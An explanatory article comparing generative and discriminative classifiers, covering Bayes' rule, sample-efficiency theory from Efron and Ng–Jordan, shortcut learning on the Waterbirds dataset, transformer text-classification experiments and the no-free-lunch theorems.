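# Generative and Discriminative Classifiers Under Distribution Shift: Why Neither Always Wins

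## Two ways to learn a classifier, and what can change after training

A classifier is a rule that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "waterbird" or "landbird" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. In machine learning, a program derives the rule from training examples, which are inputs already labeled with the correct class. The two broad kinds of classifier differ in what they model. A generative classifier models what the inputs of each class look like, and assigns a new input to the class that makes it most probable, after allowing for how common each class is. A discriminative classifier models the label given the input, or just the boundary between the classes, without modeling the inputs themselves. Researchers have compared the two since the 1970s. Much of the recent interest is in data that change after training, because a classifier can score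 well on familiar data by relying on patterns that don't hold elsewhere.

### Bayes' rule and the two families

Let x stand for the input and y for the label. The prior, p(y), is the share of each class before anyone looks at the input. The class-conditional distribution, p(x|y), describes how inputs vary within a class, for instance how probable a given arrangement of pixels is among photographs of waterbirds. A classifier needs the reverse, p(y|x), the probability of each class given this particular input. Bayes' rule supplies it:

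p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(x) is the sum of p(x|y)p(y) over all classes. Since p(x) is the same for every class, the most probable class is the one with the largest product p(x|y)p(y).

A generative classifier estimates p(x|y) and p(y) from the training data, then uses Bayes' rule to compute p(y|x). A discriminative classifier estimates p(y|x) directly. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) defines generative classifiers as models of the joint distribution p(x, y), which is equivalent because p(x, y) = p(x|y)p(y). It counts as discriminative both models of p(y|x) and methods that map inputs to labels without using probabilities.

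### One feature, two Gaussian classes

A small example shows the difference. Ronald Fisher published measurements of 50 flowers from each of three iris species. *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI* (Mardia, 2023) gives the average petal length as 4.260 cm for *Iris versicolor* and 5.552 cm for *Iris virginica*. Suppose petal length is the only feature, that it follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution within each species, and that both species have a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, a round figure chosen for illustration.

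The generative learner estimates the two means, the common spread and the share of each species. For a flower with petals 5.1 cm long, the virginica curve has a height of about 0.53 and the versicolor curve about 0.19. If the species are equally common, Bayes' rule gives virginica a probability of 0.53 / (0.53 + 0.19), or roughly 73%. The boundary is then where the two curves cross, at 4.906 cm, halfway between the means. It follows from the estimates and is not fitted separately. If versicolor were nine times as common as virginica, the same flower would have only a 23% chance of being virginica, and the boundary would move up to about 5.33 cm.

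Taking logarithms makes the structure plainer. Write μ₀ for the versicolor mean, μ₁ for the virginica mean and σ for the spread. Then the log of the odds on virginica is a straight line in x:

log [p(virginica|x) / p(versicolor|x)] = wx + b

with w = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ² and b = (μ₀² − μ₁²)/(2σ²) + log [p(virginica)/p(versicolor)]

With equally common species, w = 5.17 and b = −25.35. In the textbook chapter *Generative and Discriminative Classifiers*, Mitchell (2017) derives the same form for any number of features that vary independently within each class. He then points out that w and b can be estimated directly, without first estimating the means and the spread. Logistic regression, the discriminative learner, does this by choosing the w and b that give the observed labels the highest probability, given the observed petals. It adjusts them in small steps, and in each step every flower contributes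 to the change in w in proportion to its prediction error, the gap between its actual label and its predicted probability.

So the two learners can end up with the same kind of boundary and still use the data differently. If we add one unusual virginica flower with 9 cm petals, the generative learner includes it in the average, which raises the virginica mean by about 0.07 cm and moves the boundary by half that. Logistic regression, with the values above, already gives this flower a probability of being virginica that is within one part in a billion of 1. The flower's error is therefore practically zero, and adding it has almost no effect on the boundary. With several features and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, the generative method becomes linear discriminant analysis (LDA). LDA and logistic regression are the pair that theorists most often compare.

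Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trace generative classifiers back at least to Fisher (1936), in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, the paper with the iris data. This is right but slightly simplifies the history. Fisher looked for the weighted sum of four measurements that maximizes the difference between species means relative to the spread within species. As Mardia notes, this requires no assumption about distributions, and Fisher assumed normality only to calculate the error rate. Two years later, Fisher (1938), in *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements*, described the function as the linear one that discriminates best between chosen classes. His method can still be read as generative because Bayes' rule gives the same weighted sum when the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance. The Gaussian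 part of that assumption is reasonable for the irises, since Mardia tested the four measurements for skewness and kurtosis and found no significant departure from normality in any of the three species.

### Vapnik's argument for going direct

Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, thought one should not model each class if the aim is only to tell the classes apart. Ng and Jordan quote his advice to solve the classification problem directly and "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". Modelling p(x|y) is the more general problem because p(x|y) and p(y) together determine p(y|x), but p(y|x) does not determine p(x|y).

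The extra generality can make a model harder to learn. Mitchell considers inputs made of n yes-or-no features and two classes. Describing p(x|y) with no simplifying assumption takes 2(2ⁿ − 1) numbers, or about 2.1 billion for 30 features, and a learner would have to see most combinations several times to estimate them well. Generative classifiers therefore always assume some shape for p(x|y). If they assume the features are independent within each class, for example, 60 numbers are enough. But if the assumption is false, it can put the boundary in the wrong place. Photographs are even harder to model, since p(x|y) has to account for feathers, waves, foliage and lighting, most of which have no bearing on the label.

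In 2001, Ng and Jordan reported a prevailing consensus that discriminative classifiers were almost always preferable, leaving aside computation and matters such as missing data. But the argument for discriminative classifiers treats the classification problem as fixed. It addresses how to use limited data on one task, and it is less clear how it applies when the task in use differs from the one in training.

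### What can change after training

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify a scan's hospital from signs such as a metal token visible in the image. By combining this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital, it could predict well on the original hospitals' scans while using little information from the lungs.

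Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. Under subpopulation shift, the same types of example occur in training and in use, but their proportions change. Under domain shift, the data come from a new source. In one of their benchmarks, for example, the training tissue slides come from three hospitals and the test slides from a fourth. Theorists also define simpler cases, such as covariate shift, where p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not, and label shift, where p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not.

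Our running example is the Waterbirds dataset, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

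Three kinds of feature are present in such a picture:

- A core feature keeps its relation to the label when the data shift. The shape of the bill or the feet would be one.
- A shortcut feature, which many papers call a spurious feature, correlates with the label in training, but the correlation may vanish or reverse later. The background is the shortcut in Waterbirds.
- A noise feature has no relation to the label, like the position of one particular twig. A model can still use it to recognise, and so memorise, an individual training image.

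Which features count as core depends on the shift being considered. If waterbirds never left the water, the background would be as useful as the bill for identifying them. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though people usually agree on it.

### How an average hides a failure

The shortcut and the label together split the data into four groups. The shortcut agrees with the label in the majority groups, waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, and disagrees in the minority groups, waterbirds over land and landbirds over water. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy across the four groups.

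A test set of 1,000 photographs might have 900 from the majority groups and 100 from the two minority groups, 50 in each. A classifier that relies heavily on the background labels all 900 majority photographs correctly, but only half of each minority group. Its average accuracy is 95% (950 out of 1,000), but its worst-group accuracy is 50%, which is no better than chance with two classes. A second classifier relies on the bird and gets 92% right in every group. The table shows how both classifiers perform as the share of minority photographs changes.

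| Share of photographs in the minority groups | Classifier leaning on the background | Classifier going by the bird |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in training | 95% | 92% |
| 50% | 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 55% | 92% |

The top row gives in-distribution (ID) accuracy, measured on test data drawn like the training data. The other two rows give out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, measured on shifted data. Anyone choosing by ID accuracy would pick the classifier that relies on the background, which becomes the worse choice once the minority share exceeds 16%. For subpopulation shifts, researchers usually report worst-group accuracy because overall accuracy cannot fall below it, however the group proportions change.

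The real figures follow a similar pattern. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds in the usual way, by minimising the average loss over the training set. It labelled every training image correctly. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average, weighted by the group sizes in training, and 60.0% on the worst group. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the training images, so a model that mislabelled every waterbird on land would lose little more than one point of this weighted average.

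Worst-group accuracy also doesn't account for changes within each group. In October 2025, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reported tests on *Waterbirds* in which the mix of species within the minority group changed as well. Most earlier methods lost worst-group accuracy, one of them by about 34.7%. The paper also gives results for a version of the dataset with corrected labels, because some of the errors counted in such scores may come from mislabeled images.

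### What the training data leave open

The ResNet-50 made no mistakes on its training images, but this doesn't show which rule it learned, because at least two rules would give the same result. It could classify by the bird, or it could classify by the background and memorise the exceptions, about 240 images out of 4,795, with the help of noise features. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one answer over others that fit the training data equally well. According to Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, a model large enough to fit everything relies on its inductive bias to determine which features to use and which examples to memorise.

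In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task using shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It was fully connected, meaning that it treated every pixel as a separate input, and it learned location. When the objects moved, its accuracy fell to chance. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken that shortcut with the same images, so the difference comes from inductive bias. Architecture is one source of that bias, and Geirhos and colleagues also list the training data, the optimisation procedure and the loss function, which is the quantity that training minimises.

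Choosing between generative and discriminative training means choosing a loss function, which changes the inductive bias. Li and colleagues start from the intuitive hypothesis that generative training improves this bias, because a discriminative learner can use any feature that suffices to separate the classes, while a generative one has to model the whole image, including the bird. But a good model of waterbird photographs also captures that most of them show water, so it assigns a low probability to a waterbird in a bamboo forest. Modelling the bird does not by itself determine how much the bird counts relative to the background when they point to different classes.

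Does either family consistently do better once the data shift? Why does no inductive bias work best on every problem, even one that looks as sensible as modelling the whole input? How do the strength of the shortcut, the reliability of the core feature and the amount of noise there is to memorise determine when the generative approach should help?

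## Which family needs fewer examples: results since 1975

When test data come from the same source as the training data, generative and discriminative classifiers often reach similar accuracy eventually, but in practice they differ in how many labeled examples they need to get there. Most of the theory covers this case, which is also the source of the usual rule of thumb that generative classifiers do better with few examples and discriminative classifiers with many. The rule is well supported for the simple classifiers that theorists studied first, but it depends on conditions that real data may not meet and, for neural networks, on the size of the model.

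### When the classes really are Gaussian

*The Efficiency of Logistic Regression Compared to Normal Discriminant Analysis* (Bradley Efron, 1975) studies both methods in the setting that suits LDA best, where the two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix. Both methods then converge to the best possible boundary, so only their speed differs. With m training examples, the expected error of either method exceeds the lowest possible error by an amount that shrinks like 1/m. Efron divided LDA's excess error by that of logistic regression and took the limit as m grows. If this ratio, the relative efficiency, is 0.5, logistic regression needs twice as many examples as LDA to reach the same accuracy.

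The ratio depends on Δ, the distance between the class means measured in within-class standard deviations. When there are several features, Δ also accounts for their correlations. *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?* (Lee and Wang, 2012) reprints Efron's figures, and the last column of the table follows from those figures.

| Δ | Lowest possible error | Relative efficiency of logistic regression | Examples it needs for every 100 that LDA needs |
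|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.995 | 101 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.899 | 111 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.641 | 156 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.343 | 292 |

For the irises in the earlier example, Δ is about 2.6, so logistic regression would need roughly 30% more flowers. Examples far from the boundary, like the 9 cm flower, have almost no effect on logistic regression. When the classes are further apart, more examples lie far from the boundary, so logistic regression effectively uses less of the data.

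The difference in actual error can still be small. Lee and Wang's formula gives an expected error of about 7.4% for LDA and about 7.8% for logistic regression with Δ = 3, five features and 100 examples, when the best possible is 6.7%. Lee and Wang also simulated training sets of 50 to 1,000 examples and found that the theoretical ranking held at moderate sizes.

Lee and Wang calculated the same ratio for other discriminative methods. At Δ = 3, the support vector machine, which fits a boundary with a wide margin on both sides, has a relative efficiency of 0.541. Boosting, which gives more weight to the examples that are hardest to classify, has a relative efficiency of only 0.343. But a smooth variant of the support vector machine, which squares the penalty for examples inside the margin, reaches 0.678, higher than logistic regression. The efficiency lost by not modeling the inputs therefore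 varies a good deal with the loss function.

All of these figures assume Gaussian classes. If one virginica in ten instead had petals 9 cm long, LDA would include these flowers in the virginica average, and its boundary would settle at 5.08 cm, although the best cut is at 4.93 cm. Its error would be about 10.3% instead of 9.3%, however many flowers the botanist measured. Logistic regression would settle almost exactly on the best cut.

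### A pair that differs only in the fitting

Ng and Jordan studied what happens when the assumed model may be wrong. To isolate the effect of the training method, they compared two classifiers from the same family of models, fitted by different criteria, which they call a generative-discriminative pair. The generative classifier's parameters maximize the joint probability of the inputs and labels. The discriminative classifier's parameters either maximize the probability of the labels given the inputs or minimize the number of mistakes on the training set. LDA and logistic regression form one such pair, but Ng and Jordan analyzed another, naive Bayes and logistic regression.

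Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class. With yes-or-no features, training only requires counting, for instance how many spam emails contain a given word. With continuous features, it models each one as a Gaussian whose mean depends on the class but whose variance does not, which amounts to LDA with all correlations set to zero. In both cases the score for a new input is a sum with one term per feature, so the boundary is linear, as in logistic regression.

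Their Proposition 1 is that, with unlimited data, the discriminative member's error is no higher than the generative member's. This is because the discriminative member converges to the lowest error that any linear classifier can reach. Naive Bayes also produces a linear classifier, so its error can't be lower.

A small example shows how naive Bayes can do worse than logistic regression. Suppose spam and ordinary emails are equally common, and a filter has three yes-or-no features. One feature matches the label 80% of the time. The other two are words that always occur together, and they match the label 70% of the time, independently of the 80% feature. The best rule is to follow the 80% feature, which gives an error of 20%. Naive Bayes gives that feature a weight of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and each of the paired words a weight of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. This counts the same evidence twice, so the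 pair outweighs the 80% feature by 1.69 to 1.39 whenever they conflict. The error is then 30%, and more data won't reduce it. Logistic regression can give the pair a total weight of 0.85 and reach an error of 20%.

The formal analysis behind this proposition covers a learner that directly minimizes the number of training mistakes, but ordinary logistic regression maximizes the probability of the labels instead, as a computationally convenient approximation. More important for shifted data, "lowest error" here means lowest on data like the training data, and a linear classifier may achieve this by relying on a shortcut. Generative classifiers are not automatically protected either, since LDA gives a shortcut some weight even with unlimited training data.

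### Order n examples against order log n

By Proposition 2, the discriminative member's error exceeds its own limit by at most order √((n/m) log(m/n)), with high probability, where n is the number of features and m is the number of training examples. To keep this excess within a fixed tolerance, m therefore has to grow in proportion to n. This standard result from Vapnik's theory rests on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way, which is about n for linear classifiers. No better rate is possible in the worst case.

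For naive Bayes, the number of examples needed grows much more slowly. Lemma 3 shows that the estimated parameters all come close to their limiting values once m is of order log n. With yes-or-no features, naive Bayes has 2n feature probabilities to estimate, one for each feature in each class. With k examples of each class, the chance that a particular estimate is off by more than 0.1 is at most 2·exp(−0.02k). The chance that at least one of the 2n estimates is off by that much is at most 2n times this bound, or 4n·exp(−0.02k), and k = 50·ln(80n) examples per class is enough to keep it to 5%. The growth is logarithmic because each extra example cuts the bound by a constant factor, so 230 more examples per class are enough for a hundred times as many features.

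| Features | Examples per class for naive Bayes, by this bound | Examples at ten per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 450 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 680 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 910 | 10,000,000 |

The last column illustrates the linear growth in Proposition 2, using ten examples per feature. The number ten is arbitrary, because the proposition gives only the rate of growth.

Accurate parameters don't guarantee accurate predictions, however, because the naive Bayes score adds up n terms. If each is slightly off, the total can be off by as much as order n·√(log n / m). Theorem 4 bounds the extra error by the probability that naive Bayes with unlimited data would classify a test example correctly, but with a score so close to zero that the accumulated errors could flip the prediction. If few scores lie that close to zero, order log n examples are enough.

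That requires that neither class be too rare and that no feature be almost constant within a class. A fixed fraction of the features must also differ between the classes by at least some fixed amount, so that the typical score grows in proportion to n and keeps up with the accumulated errors. Finally, the scores must not vary so much that many end up near zero. If the features are independent within each class, the share of scores near zero falls exponentially as n grows. With strongly dependent features, Ng and Jordan have only a loose bound on that share, and in the worst case the bound doesn't shrink as n grows.

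The condition on informative features is hard to meet. If a collection of emails contains 10,000 different words and only ten of them distinguish spam, all 10,000 add estimation error to the score but only those ten add signal. Photographs raise a similar problem because most of their pixels show background.

The independence assumption also explains why Efron found only a modest advantage for the generative method. LDA with a full covariance matrix has to estimate the correlation between every pair of features. Ng and Jordan point out that with fewer than order n examples, the estimated matrix is singular, so LDA can't invert it as the method requires. LDA in that form therefore can't learn much faster than logistic regression. Naive Bayes gets much of its speed from not estimating correlations.

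### Fifteen datasets and a replication

If naive Bayes needs fewer examples than logistic regression to approach its final error, but that error is higher, its learning curve should start below that of logistic regression and later cross it. Ng and Jordan call this pattern two regimes. They looked for it in 15 datasets from the public UCI repository, eight with continuous features and seven with discrete ones. For each dataset, they averaged the error over 1,000 random splits into training and test data. The curves mostly followed the prediction. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, which they attributed to the datasets being too small for the second regime to appear.

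Ng and Jordan's logistic regression was fairly weak in one respect, because it had no regularization, such as a penalty on large weights. When several boundaries separated the training examples perfectly, the program picked one at random. Ng and Jordan acknowledge that regularization often improves logistic regression in practice. The lack of regularization may explain some of naive Bayes's early lead, since perfect separation is most common with few examples.

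Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, repeated the experiments and concluded that the two regimes "may not be so reliable". They objected in particular to pairing naive Bayes with logistic regression. Naive Bayes assumes independent features and logistic regression doesn't, so the comparison mixes the effect of modeling the inputs with the effect of that assumption. LDA with a full covariance matrix is a closer match for logistic regression.

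The two regimes appeared in all eight continuous datasets with the independence assumption, and in six with the full covariance matrix. With the full matrix, LDA still did better than logistic regression when there were few examples, but the two were roughly level when there were many. The pattern appeared in only three of the seven discrete datasets. The other four had between 24 and 277 usable examples, which fits the explanation that they were too small, although the pattern did appear in a set of voting records with only 232. Some of these results are also less reliable because the features were selected using all the observations, including the test examples.

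Xue and Titterington then simulated 16 datasets with controlled input distributions. When the data met the assumptions of a version of LDA, that version performed best at every training size they tried. With log-normal data, which are skewed and heavy-tailed, logistic regression generally did better, especially with larger training sets, and LDA showed no convincing sign of approaching its limit faster. The simulated data had only two features, too few to test log n against n, which hardly differ at that size. The results do suggest that the fit between model and data can matter more than the number of examples. Xue and Titterington conclude that no general criterion exists for choosing between the two approaches on real datasets, and that the choice depends on whether one has more confidence in one's model of p(x, y) or of p(y|x).

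### What a wrong model costs

Liang and Jordan (2008), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of Generative, Discriminative, and Pseudolikelihood Estimators*, made this dependence on the model precise. They measured prediction by log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label. They split the excess over the best possible log-loss into approximation error, which remains even with unlimited data, and estimation error, which comes from having a finite number of examples.

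If the model is correct, both methods have zero approximation error, and the generative method has lower or equal estimation error as the number of examples grows. A discriminative method learns only from how the labels vary given the inputs, so it ignores any information about the parameters in the inputs alone. For example, with one binary input, a binary label and all four combinations equally likely, the average excess loss after m examples is 3/(4m) for the generative method and 1/m for the discriminative one, so the generative method needs 75 examples to match the discriminative method with 100.

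If the model is wrong, the discriminative method does better on both parts of the error. It is trained on the same log-loss used to evaluate it, and its estimation error still shrinks like 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. The generative method optimizes a different quantity, and its estimation error generally shrinks only like 1/√m. Going from 100 to 10,000 examples divides the discriminative estimation error by about 100 and the generative one by about 10.

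This need not contradict Ng and Jordan, whose naive Bayes learns fast despite a wrong model, because the two analyses consider different limits. Liang and Jordan fix the number of features and let the number of examples grow forever, while Ng and Jordan ask how many examples are enough as the number of features grows. Liang and Jordan's result therefore may not describe learning from few examples. They note that their limit magnifies the effect of tiny errors in the model, and they expect the generative method to still do better at moderate sample sizes if the model is only slightly wrong.

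### Several classes and features from deep networks

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, closed the gap in Ng and Jordan's proof for ordinary logistic regression. They analyzed the logistic loss used in practice and extended the results from two classes to any fixed number. Naive Bayes still needs order log n examples to approach its limit, and logistic regression needs order n. The conditions are similar to Ng and Jordan's, requiring that any two classes differ on a constant fraction of the features and that the scores not vary too much. For logistic regression, they also assume that a linear classifier can come close to the best achievable loss, which they admit is hard to verify.

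The linear case still matters because a common way to use a large pre-trained network is to freeze it and train only a linear classifier, by default logistic regression, on the features it computes. Zheng and colleagues tried naive Bayes instead on features from seven vision models, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Naive Bayes approached its own limiting error faster than logistic regression did in every setting, but this helps little if that error is high. In only half of the experiments did naive Bayes lead with few examples before logistic regression overtook it.

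The crossover appeared mostly with networks pre-trained on labeled or captioned images, and less often with those pre-trained on images alone. Zheng and colleagues suggest that labels make the features of different classes easier to separate, but their measurements only partly support this. On CIFAR-10, their index of separation between the least distinct classes was 0.203 for CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, and 0.06 for a ResNet trained on labels. However, it was only 0.004 for a vision transformer trained on labels, lower than for three of the four models trained without labels or captions.

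### Transformers on nine text datasets

None of this theory covers a network that learns its own features. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, ran the largest comparison of this kind for text, using transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They trained five types of classifier:

- The encoder is the discriminative one. It turns the whole text into a vector and computes a probability for each label from that.
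- The autoregressive model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, with the label placed in front of the text. To classify, it scores the text once for each possible label, and the label that makes the text most probable wins.
- The pseudo-generative autoregressive model has the label at the end. It predicts the text and then the label, so one pass is enough.
- The masked language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens. At test time it fills in a blank after the words "The label is". Kasa and colleagues also class this as pseudo-generative.
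- The diffusion model learns to restore text from which more and more tokens have been removed, and also classifies by filling in a missing label.

Only the autoregressive model that puts the label before the text classifies using p(x|y), as Bayes' rule requires. Kasa and colleagues also count the diffusion model as generative because it learns the text and label jointly. Their formula for the autoregressive model omits the prior p(y), which could make the model less accurate when the classes are imbalanced, as in a set of tweets where 77.5% of the training examples belong to one of three classes.

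The nine datasets include news topics, film reviews, emotions, financial tweets and hate speech, with 6,920 to 120,000 training examples and two to six classes. Kasa and colleagues trained every model from scratch on 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 examples and on the full data. They used networks of one, six and twelve layers and repeated each run with three random seeds, for a total of 2,835 runs. They scored the models by weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and weights the classes by their size.

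With one layer, the two regimes were absent. All five types performed close to chance with little data, and only the encoder kept improving as the data grew. With six layers, the diffusion model and the encoder showed the classical pattern. Diffusion did best on all nine datasets when data were scarce, and the encoder overtook it with more data. With twelve layers, the autoregressive and diffusion models beat the encoder with little data, and their lead shrank as the data increased. With much data, the masked language model, not the encoder, did best on all nine datasets.

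Putting the label at the end generally gave worse and more variable results with few examples, but better results with many. Li and colleagues had reported that the end position worked better on familiar data, but they had tested only with full training sets.

Kasa and colleagues explain the effect of model size through the training objective. The log of p(x, y) is log p(x) plus log p(y|x), so a model of the joint distribution has to learn to predict both the text and the label. A small network lacks the capacity for both. In a large one, learning to predict the text may act like built-in pre-training, which is how they explain the masked language model's success. This is plausible, but the experiments don't separate this effect from other differences between the models. The encoder was trained for 30 passes through the data, the masked language model for 200, and the autoregressive models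 for up to 100. The diffusion model was also larger than the encoder, with about 160 million parameters against 110 million, although enlarging the encoder to match made no difference.

Calibration and training time also matter when data are scarce. On the five-class film review dataset, the encoder's probabilities were well calibrated at every training size, meaning that they matched how often its predictions were correct. The masked language model reached similar calibration only with a lot of data, and the version of the diffusion model tested gave no graded probabilities. With twelve layers, the encoder took two to five hours to train on the full data, while the others took five to twelve.

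Kasa and colleagues also corrupted the inputs of the six- and twelve-layer models trained on the full data. They either deleted some of the tokens at random or replaced them with random ones, and recorded the lowest share of corrupted tokens at which the F1 score dropped by 10%. Higher numbers in the table mean the model tolerated more corruption.

| Classifier | Deletion, 6 layers | Deletion, 12 layers | Replacement, 6 layers | Replacement, 12 layers |
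|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 47.8% | 51.1% | 37.8% | 32.2% |
| Autoregressive, label first | 46.7% | 37.8% | 30.0% | 28.9% |
| Autoregressive, label last | 51.1% | 46.7% | 21.1% | 22.2% |
| Masked language model | 46.7% | 34.4% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Diffusion | 53.3% | 54.4% | 34.4% | 35.6% |

The diffusion model tolerated the most corruption in three of the four settings, and the encoder did in the other. One of the two autoregressive versions tolerated the least, or tied for the least, in three. So neither family was consistently more tolerant, and the diffusion model's advantage may come from being trained to repair damaged text. Replacing words hurt every model more than deleting them, probably because a random word adds misleading context, while a deletion only removes context.

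Random corruption is also an unusual kind of shift because it damages informative and misleading words alike. A classifier can therefore tolerate it well and still depend on a shortcut. Kasa and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to distribution shifts, which the same group tested in 2026.

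## The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s and the replies to them

Xue and Titterington found no general criterion for choosing between generative and discriminative classifiers on real data. The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s imply that no criterion can work for every possible problem, because all learners have the same average error when every problem counts equally. Most of the later dispute is about whether that average matters.

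### What Wolpert proved

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learners by their off-training-set error, the share of mistakes on inputs not in the training data. In the simplest case there are finitely many inputs and labels, and a target function gives every input its correct label. A learner is any rule that turns labeled training examples into predictions for other inputs. Wolpert showed that every learner has the same off-training-set error when it is averaged over all possible target functions with equal weight. This holds for any choice of training inputs and extends to noisy labels, though not to every way of scoring mistakes.

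Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give this average error rate as (|Y| − 1)/|Y|, where |Y| is the number of labels. It is 50% for two labels and 90% for ten, the same as random guessing.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that the finite case needs only counting. Suppose there are n inputs and k labels, and the learner trains on m of the inputs.

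1. Each input can have any of the k labels, so there are kⁿ target functions.
2. Once the training labels are known, the other n − m inputs are still free. So kⁿ⁻ᵐ target functions agree with the training data.
3. At any one unseen input, each label is correct in exactly one k-th of those functions.
4. The learner receives the same training data whichever of them is the true one, so it makes the same prediction in all of them. That prediction is right in 1/k of the cases and wrong in (k − 1)/k.

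The same count applies to every unseen input and every possible set of training labels, so it also applies to the average over all of them.

### Eight labelings, two learners

Suppose bills come in only three lengths, 1, 2 and 3 cm, and the length determines whether a bird is a waterbird (W) or a landbird (L). There are 2³ = 8 possible labelings. WLL, for example, means only the birds with the shortest bills are waterbirds. Two learners are given the labels at 1 and 2 cm and must predict the label at 3 cm.

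The discriminative learner is logistic regression. If the two training labels differ, its boundary falls between 1 and 2 cm, and if they are the same, it predicts that label everywhere. Either way, it gives the 3 cm bird the same label as the 2 cm bird.

The generative learner treats the two classes as equally common and fits each with a Gaussian of the same spread. It centers each Gaussian on the average of that class's examples and one imaginary 2 cm bird, so that a class without examples has a center too. If both training birds are waterbirds, the waterbird center is at 1.67 cm and the landbird center stays at 2 cm. The 3 cm bird is closer to the landbird center, so the learner predicts landbird. If the 1 cm bird is a waterbird and the 2 cm bird a landbird, the centers are at 1.5 and 2 cm, and the learner again predicts landbird.

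| Labels at 1 and 2 cm | Labelings that remain | Logistic regression predicts | It is right in | Generative learner predicts | It is right in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, W | WWW, WWL | W | WWW | L | WWL |
| W, L | WLW, WLL | L | WLL | L | WLL |
| L, W | LWW, LWL | W | LWW | W | LWW |
| L, L | LLW, LLL | L | LLL | W | LLW |

Each learner is right in four of the eight labelings, an accuracy of one half, which is the same as that of a learner that always predicts "waterbird".

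With more unseen inputs, every learner has the same spread of scores as well as the same average. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) describes bowls of oatmeal by three yes-or-no features, which makes eight possible bowls and 256 ways to label them as tasty or not. After a learner has seen the labels of six bowls, four labelings remain possible. Whatever it predicts for the last two bowls, it gets both right in one of these labelings, one right in two, and neither right in the fourth.

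### What equal averages leave open

The tie between the two learners disappears once some labelings are ruled out. Suppose both kinds of bird occur and a single cut-off length separates them, which leaves WWL, WLL, LWW and LLW. The generative learner is right in all four cases and logistic regression in only two. If instead all the birds are of one kind, leaving only WWW and LLL, logistic regression is always right and the generative learner is always wrong.

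The theorem therefore allows one method to beat another on every problem anyone cares about. The blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) makes this point against people who cite the theorem to show that gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, can't always beat neural networks. Its author doubts that many such strict rankings exist among common methods, but knows of no theoretical reason why they couldn't where learning is possible at all.

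The uniform average gives all target functions equal weight, which amounts to assuming that a fair coin decides each unseen label, regardless of the training data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who called this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". It is unsurprising that all methods tie under this assumption.

Some versions of the theorem need no average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker statement, that for every learner that uses only data there is a problem on which it does badly and another such learner does well. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves results of this kind for learners that predict the next digit in an endless sequence of zeros and ones. For some versions of the task, every method has an "evil twin" that succeeds on an entirely different set of sequences. For others, every method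 has a rival that succeeds on all the same sequences and on others too, so some methods are better than others but none is best.

### A preference for simple rules

Lattimore and Hutter want to replace the uniform average with one that favors simple problems. They note that under the uniform average, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string. A very short program can produce a million ones, but the results of a million coin tosses need a program about a million bits long. Their average roughly halves a labeling's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program.

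With this weighting, Lattimore and Hutter prove that some learner has an expected error below one half when there are two labels, a fixed number of unseen inputs and enough inputs in total. The learner in the proof only has to predict 1 for the unseen inputs when all the training labels are 1. This is enough because the all-1 labeling is so simple that its weight stays above a fixed level however many inputs there are. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak".

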